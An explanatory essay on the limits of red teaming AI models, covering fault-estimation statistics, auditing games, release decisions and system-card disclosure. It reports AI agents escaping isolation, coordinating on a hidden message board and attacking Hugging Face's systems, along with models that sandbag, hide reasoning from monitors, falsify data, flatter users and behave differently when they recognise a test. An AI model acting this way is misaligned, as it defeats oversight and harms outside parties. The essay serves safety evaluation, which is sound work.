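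Developers can measure part of a team's skill more cheaply by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Harlan Mills proposed this for ordinary software in 1972, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes using it to test security teams. With an AI model, a developer might train a copy to give dangerous advice on one narrow subject, or switch off a filter for certain requests, without telling the testers.

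Suppose the developer plants 20 faults and the testers find 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. If the testers also find 30 real faults, the estimated total of real faults is 30/0.6 = 50, so they have probably missed about 20. Across the 95% interval, the number missed ranges from about 8 to nearly 50.

Planted faults are especially useful when testers find nothing real, because they show whether the team can find faults. If the team has a 60% chance of detecting each fault, it has a 40% chance of missing a single real fault, but only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing all of five independent ones. A clean result is therefore good evidence against many faults but weak evidence against one.

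All of this assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The software reliability specialist John Musa and colleagues objected that planted faults are much easier to find, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* by Briand, El Emam and colleagues. That seems likely for AI models too, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. If testers find 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, and they find 30 real faults, they would estimate a total of 50 real faults when there are actually 100.

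Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A developer can reduce this problem by planting faults that resemble ones users found in earlier models, including some that took a long time to discover. Even then, the share of planted faults that testers find is probably a best case. A low share is more informative than a high one, since a team that misses easy planted faults is unlikely to do better on real ones.

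### Comparing what two teams found

In the other method, which needs no planted faults, two teams test the same model separately and the developer counts the faults that both teams found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 5 are the same. Team B found 5 of team A's 20, which suggests that it detects about a quarter of all faults. If its 15 are a quarter of the total, the total is

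20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together the teams have found 30 different faults, so this suggests that another 30 remain.

The estimate is very rough because it depends heavily on the small number in the denominator. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted formula to estimate how many cases two databases had missed. The formula adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. For the teams' counts, it gives 55, with a 95% interval that extends to more than 80. At the lower end of that interval, the teams might already have found everything.

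The estimate also depends heavily on which faults count as the same. If team A gets a dangerous recipe by asking the model to play a chemist and team B gets it by asking for a scene in a novel, they may have found one fault or two. The estimate rises to 100 if a strict reviewer accepts only 3 matches and falls to about 38 if a lenient one accepts 8. The developer should therefore write down the matching rule before seeing the lists.

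A more serious problem is that both teams probably use the same heuristics. Suppose the model has 120 faults, 60 in areas that both teams think to test and 60 in areas that neither does. If the teams find 20 and 15 faults in the first group, the expected overlap is 5, as above. The estimate is again 60, which misses the entire second group. If all 120 faults were equally easy to find, the expected overlap would be only 2.5, so the shared heuristics double the overlap and thereby halve the estimate.

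Epidemiologists see the same effect when one source of cases feeds into another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this dependence makes the estimated number of cases too low, and strongly recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can check for it.

Evidence from software inspection supports the same conclusion. Briand and colleagues tested statistical models that estimate the total number of defects in a document. They used data from earlier experiments in which professionals at NASA had inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions, and compared the estimates with the number of defects known to exist. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and with three, even the best practical choice was typically off by more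 than 27%. With four or five inspectors, models that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. The documents had a few dozen defects at most, so estimates for an AI model could easily have larger errors.

It makes sense to give both teams the same scope, recruit them from different backgrounds, and keep them from sharing notes. If one team tests voice and the other tests images, they will have few faults in common even if they have found nearly everything, and an estimate of total faults based on that overlap will be much too high. Both teams also need the same version of the model, because fixes made between the two rounds would remove faults that the second team might have found again.

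This method gives no result when both teams find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The developer then has to use planted faults or random sampling instead.

There may be no fixed total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered flaws in modern software is effectively unlimited. The argument concerns conventional software, but a language model has a vastly larger input space and probably has no fewer flaws. An estimate of 60 is best understood as the number of faults that teams like these could eventually find with the methods they used. Spring advises prioritising fast fixes and systems that can withstand a failure, because continued searching will reduce the number of flaws but never eliminate them.

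## Faults that testing by hand misses

More testing of the same kind would eventually find many of the faults that a first round missed, but it would help very little with others. A model may misbehave only under a condition that nobody thinks to try, or it may recognise the test and behave well. Some failures appear only after many AI agents have worked for days, and some harms become visible only when thousands of people use a product.

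### Rare triggers and hidden aims

Testers can find a fault only if they create the conditions that trigger it, and a model might also conceal the fault when asked about it. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another team looks for it. The method resembles planting faults to measure what share of them a team finds, except that the model is also trained not to reveal its fault.

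Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human research teams had to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to hide. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce, so human teams can play only a few games, which isn't enough to show how reliable a method is.

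Anthropic later set the same challenge for an AI agent, which could play as often as needed. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. People who test by hand with black-box access have neither of these tools. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

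Chatting with a model can reveal some hidden behaviours but misses others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to them. An AI investigator with the same chat functions as a human user identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, a generous measure because it could make ten guesses per run. It reliably spotted behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but recognised excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs.

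The best extra tool, which tried many varied prompts automatically, raised the investigator's overall success rate to 58.0%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it. The tool helped much less when they had used example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which planting method better resembles how faults arise naturally, so the 58% is a poor guide to the detection rate in a real audit. The investigator was also a small 2025 model, and a current one would probably do better.

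People can still add a lot to an automated search. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game with two benign models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, but its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages obscured it. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

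Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. The saboteur models had not been trained to hide from auditors, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

Concealed abilities have proved much harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that sandbag, or perform below their true ability on a test. Two of the five models underperformed unless given a hidden cue. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits intended to mislead the auditors.

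Auditors spent 160 person-hours examining five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). They read transcripts, tried prompts and probed the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and the only model they were confident should be deployed was a sandbagger. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. The extra work exposed the sandbagger they had cleared, but by then they had become less suspicious of the other one, and they finished with two of the five classified correctly.

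A single team judging five models can't provide a reliable detection rate. The models' creators also set out to fool the auditors, and accidental underperformance may be easier to notice. More usefully, training on one correct example of a task was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models on that task. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Manual testers who can only send prompts depend on the developer to do this before testing starts.

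### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators look for signs of it in the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. In one exercise, the model had an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions. It scored 99.6%, so it apparently didn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform. But OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples in this condition showed at least moderate signs that the model knew it was being tested, and in some the model explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging or deception test. The figure was 0% when the model had no reason to underperform. The exercise needed the incentive to test for deception, but the incentive seems to have shown the model that it was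 being tested.

A high score is weaker evidence if the model might have behaved differently without recognising the test. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of the runs that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, its chance of passing *n* independent runs is

[1 − 0.1 × (1 − a)]ⁿ.

The table shows what 30 clean runs are worth when the alternative is an acceptable model that never misbehaves.

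| Share of runs recognised as tests | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 30 | Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 24 times |
| 50% | 21% | 4.7 times |
| 90% | 74% | 1.4 times |
| 100% | 100% | none |

If the model recognises half of the runs as tests, doubling their number to 60 roughly makes up for it, but no number is enough if it recognises every run, as in the last row. This could easily happen to a team that repeats one unrealistic scenario hundreds of times.

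Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. If this holds generally, ordinary tests make models look safer than they are.

Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure rose to 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, concluded that because the model so often showed this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. According to a post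 by Igor Ivanov, Apollo gave a similar reason for being unable to properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Bad behaviour in a test can be ambiguous too. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded this. However, the institute noted that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

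OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain Astra's better results in a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown awareness. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the difference, but the check only detects awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. As models change in this way, a low measured rate of awareness becomes weaker evidence that they are unaware.

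Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during an evaluation, the evaluation should be treated much like questions the model has already seen in training.

People testing by hand can make a model less likely to notice that it is being tested by imitating real use, including untidy files and half-finished conversations. They should also ask to see the model's reasoning, and report how often it seemed aware of the test alongside how often it misbehaved.

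### Long tasks, tools and other agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises. Without any person directing them to, AI agents in the test got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

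The agents were supposed to work separately, but one of them started an improvised message board on 8 July, and others found it. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. These figures, from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), are approximate because the investigators' data left out a small part of the activity.

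OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies several conditions that made the incident possible. The agents driving it put extraordinary effort into their tasks, many of which may have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass. They could also share discoveries and pick up where others had left off. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards and without the software it uses elsewhere to monitor models' reasoning.

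A person testing one conversation at a time would have encountered almost none of these conditions. STAR's testers spent minutes on each conversation, while the agents exchanged messages for nearly three days before they attacked Hugging Face. Testers using the finished product would have been even less likely to see the problem. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

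A short test might have produced a misleading pass. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A tester who stopped at the pause would have recorded good judgement. Other agents refused to take part, so the result of testing only a handful could have depended on which ones were chosen.

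METR and Redwood had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many for people to read them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Testing long tasks by hand has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a day-long run can produce more text than its tester can check.

People could have seen this coming. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. The lesson for testers is to include impossible tasks, let some runs continue for days, and put several agents in the same environment. That requires automation, with people designing the scenarios and reading the most suspicious parts of the results.

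### Harms that appear only in wide use

Some harms don't appear in any single transcript. Suppose employers use a model to shortlist job applicants, and it recommends 50% of equally qualified men and 45% of equally qualified women. Each recommendation could look reasonable on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester would need nearly 1,600 applications from each group. A tester who compared a dozen pairs by hand would almost certainly miss the gap.

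A large automated test could find that gap before release, but it couldn't show how many employers would follow the recommendations without checking, or whether rejected applicants could appeal. Those facts about employers and the law determine how much damage the model does.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The report draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Singh and colleagues consider prompting a model to find flaws valuable, but think red teaming must also examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that uses it. Military and security red teams often do this. Research on disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger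 supports this view, because routine practices contributed to those accidents.

Singh and colleagues also ask whose interests the testing protects and who gets to define problematic behaviour. Public red-teaming events teach people how models fail, but let them examine only systems that companies have already built. The researchers want a public discussion, centred on everyday experiences of harm, about how much safety people can reasonably expect. Developers could then address those harms early in development.

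Red teamers neglect everyday advice, which users often complain about, and this gives the argument some support. Developers could correct that imbalance by testing more advice. Giving the public a say in what developers build is a much larger demand, which more testing would not meet. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) similarly said that red teaming done well can help fix vulnerabilities but leaves a gap in regulation.

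### Testing as one layer

One reply to all these objections is that hand testing is meant to be only one layer of protection. Developers also use automated tests, filters, monitoring and account enforcement, which may catch faults that hand testing misses. When outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, the model itself failed under sustained jailbreaking, but a separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the final set of safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks.

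Layers of safeguards only help when they are running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring during training and evaluation whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

Hand testing also finds serious faults, such as the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. These discoveries are still valuable, but the failures in this section make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially for agents that work for days.

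The third reply is that incidents improve the next round of tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. The UK institute also based its simulated hacking exercises on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects.

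This is progress on known problems, although OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one. Developers can also learn from an incident only after it has harmed somebody, and only if somebody notices. Hugging Face could tell that it had an intruder, but a woman who doesn't get an interview has no way of knowing that a model ranked her below an equally qualified man, so she is unlikely to file a report that could become a future test.

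## From findings to a release decision

Once a developer has confirmed a finding and graded its severity, it can fix the fault, build an automated test for similar faults, restrict who can use the model, delay the release, or accept the risk and release the model anyway. Developers often do several of these at once.

### Turning an example into a test

A tester's example shows that the model fails on one input. The developer wants a fix that also covers similar inputs, and needs a test to tell whether it does.

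OpenAI built such tests for DALL-E 3. A language model writes the requests that DALL-E 3 receives, so that model can refuse or rewrite a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. Ahmad and colleagues explain that GPT-4 expanded the testers' prompts into a larger set, and a classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model had refused each violating prompt or rewritten it sufficiently. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions much more cheaply than it could reassemble the testers.

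The test checks text, but the visual synonyms that testers used against DALL-E look harmless as text and only become a problem in the picture. GPT-4 both wrote the extra prompts and judged the results, so a trick it didn't recognise could be left out of the test and also missed when the results were judged.

Visual synonyms also show why patching the reported examples may not be enough. Suppose an image generator bans gore, and a tester gets a bloody scene by asking for a man lying in red paint. Blocking the words "red paint" would fix that example, but the next user could get the same result with ketchup or cherry syrup, because the filter checks the words in the prompt rather than the image.

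A good test can cover more than the finding that prompted it. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

### Checking that the fix worked

The simplest precaution is to hold some examples back from training. Suppose a developer has 100 variations on an attack and trains the model to refuse 50 of them. If the model then refuses all of those 50 but complies with 20 of the others, training has mostly patched the examples it used.

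OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts. Even if every failure was in the held-out half, Astra refused 83% of that half, so its resistance extends well beyond the attacks it was trained on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the cyber prompts, but that comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that broke earlier models.

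The same kind of selection can make a useless fix look good. Suppose 100 prompts each trigger a fault on 20% of attempts. Testers try each prompt once and report the 20 or so that trigger it. If the developer's fix has no effect, only about four of those 20 will trigger the fault when retested, and the developer could sincerely believe that it had fixed 80% of the faults. Retesting the old version alongside the new one would reveal the mistake, because the old version would also show the fault on only about four.

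Retests should also include harmless requests, since a model can pass a safety test by refusing too much. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent, which these percentages don't measure.

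Finally, models have to take the same version of a test for their results to be comparable. In September 2026 OpenAI slightly updated several of its alignment tests, including one that checks whether a coding agent accepts a safety reviewer's decision to block an action. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5% on the original version of that test and 7.3% on the updated one. OpenAI reran Astra and the older models on the new version, so readers can still compare their results.

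### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a candid account of how this happened.

During training, several reward signals score a model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

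Before the release, most of the evidence was favourable. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

The warning came from hands-on sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it.

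OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague objection. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test was poor evidence against the objection because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. A model that flattered its users could easily do well on such a test.

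The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

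OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By 2026 it was, and Astra's system card reports results on emotional reliance from long simulated conversations.

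Hindsight probably makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such doubts are. A company that blocked a release whenever testers had a vague feeling might never release anything, but it can investigate such feelings quickly. The testers could have written 50 prompts in which a user describes a reckless plan or an unfair grudge, run them on the old and new versions, and compared the answers without knowing which version wrote each one. That would probably have taken a day or two, and it might well have given OpenAI a measure of what felt "slightly off" to weigh against the A/B test.

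### How test results slowed Astra

OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence before Astra's release. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

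On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The test results behind the announcement were only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Later tests strengthened the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

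OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the result did not show that Astra could exploit the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours.

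By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. The disruption was due partly to test results and partly to the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Neither announcement gives the original release date, so outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay.

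The release was also narrower than usual. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The restriction therefore makes a large difference, provided that OpenAI vets people well and attackers don't take over approved accounts, which OpenAI lists among the threats it plans for.

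Anthropic had gone further with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because of a large jump in capability, Anthropic released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a model of that class reached the public in June 2026 as Fable 5, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. A narrow release can give a developer time to build the safeguards that a wider one needs.

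OpenAI put the burden of proof in different places in its two decisions. It released the GPT-4o update because nobody had shown that the model was harmful, and held Astra back because nobody could show that it was below the threshold. The written policy probably helped, since it told staff in advance what to do if a result was uncertain. But OpenAI both wrote the policy and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided.

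Astra is also only indirect evidence about manual red teaming. Benchmarks and expert-supervised trials of the model's abilities slowed the release. The jailbreaks OpenAI found led to new defences, but OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the delay to them.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Every release involves accepting some known faults. One of Astra's most serious faults is that its written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. In one test, OpenAI told models to answer questions on dangerous subjects badly and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

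OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because in other tests it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor may also be able to hide them in the tests OpenAI relies on. However, Astra hid its reasoning mostly when OpenAI told it to, and monitors that could also see its actions caught much of the sabotage in other tests. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the card doesn't state the limit.

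Anthropic also openly accepts some risk in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days before Astra's. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also tested how well a version without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people.

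A developer may be right to distrust a test, but a threshold does little if the developer can set the test aside after seeing the score. OpenAI had doubts about two of its four biology tests for Astra but still applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A developer that distrusts a test should ideally name a replacement before running the old one.

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, argued that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and clear accountability for the risks it uncovers. A developer can partly meet these needs by recording who accepted each risk, why, and what new evidence would reverse the decision.

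### What system cards disclose

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined the research literature and six early exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Many exercises had a vague purpose, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. There were no reporting standards, and specific examples were published from only three of the six. Organisers usually disclosed the cost of crowdworkers but not of experts. The follow-up, including how developers fixed the problems, varied widely.

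"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that treating red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI verges on "security theater". It proposes a list of questions for future exercises, including which version the team tested, what resources the testers had, who is responsible for each fix, and how the developer will check that the fix works.

The table applies six questions like these to the two system cards from September 2026. The Anthropic column draws mainly on the card's summary and introduction.

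| Question | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | Staff, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed red-teaming firms | Mostly staff, with METR and other outside evaluators |
| For how long? | Apollo had three days, two of them with access to the model's reasoning. The four firms' hours are not given | The summary gives no durations |
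| Which snapshot? | It varied. Apollo had a near-final version, and SecureBio had versions with and without safeguards | The final snapshots unless the card says otherwise, with the safeguards noted for each test |
| What did they find? | New jailbreaks that got help with exploits, found by OpenAI. The four firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria | No evidence of a critical jailbreak. During outside testing, the model escaped a sandbox and read files |
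| What did the developer fix? | Added defences against the new jailbreaks | Reduced false alarms in the safeguards. Safety instructions on claude.ai also improved the handling of harmful requests |
| What did it retest? | Old jailbreaks, with no material regressions | Overall misaligned behaviour, which was slightly worse than in Opus 5 and better than in Mythos 5 |

Both cards are much more specific than a bare statement that experts red teamed the model. They name outside testers, distinguish between versions and report unflattering results. Anthropic's general rule about snapshots is easier to follow than OpenAI's case-by-case descriptions. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to its card, including a correction to health scores that were wrong because of a configuration error.

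OpenAI reports that one part of its automated red teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't report how many hours people at the four firms spent testing. Feffer and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that information about the cost of experts was missing. Without the testers' hours, readers can't judge how much weight to give the firms' clean result.

Readers also can't easily follow a jailbreak of Astra from discovery to retest. OpenAI doesn't report how many new jailbreaks it found or how often they worked before and after the fixes, and says only that it is still testing the defences. Publishing the attacks themselves would help attackers, but OpenAI could safely publish the severity of each serious finding, the version tested, the type of fix, and the attack's success rates before and after the fix.

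## What outside audits have involved

The outsiders named on a system card may have done very different jobs. Some run their own tests on the model, some read and criticise the developer's tests, and some try the model on problems from their own profession. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls these independent evaluation, methodology review and subject-matter expert probing. Since early 2026, a few outsiders have also worked inside a company for weeks at a time.

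The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work by purpose. Outsiders may confirm a developer's conclusions, test whether they hold up under different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Extra staff can be very useful, but the forum acknowledges that supplying them is less relevant to checking safety claims.

### Running their own tests

OpenAI has let outsiders test unreleased models since GPT-4. One of the first groups to do so was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, and later became METR. It tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves, acquire resources and resist shutdown without human help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model was ineffective at this. But ARC couldn't give the model extra training for the task, and it never had access to the version that OpenAI released. ARC published a statement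 about the tests on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models published between that statement and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them and produced the other three, on Chinese models, without the companies' involvement. The second report appeared in August 2024, almost 17 months after the first, so regular testing of this kind is newer than the GPT-4 example suggests. METR takes no payment for the work, but developers give it access and free use of their models.

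Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. In July 2026 Apollo reported no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This finding is reassuring only if the risk from those models was already acceptable.

Governments also test models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on someone's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product.

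The team found two security vulnerabilities that it first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which uses planted instructions to take over an agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

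CAISI needed experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents to find this. Someone who only prompted the model would have missed the software flaws, and a security tester who stopped after the first analysis would have reported two bugs that seemed harmless. OpenAI had already released the product, so the exercise came too late to protect the first users.

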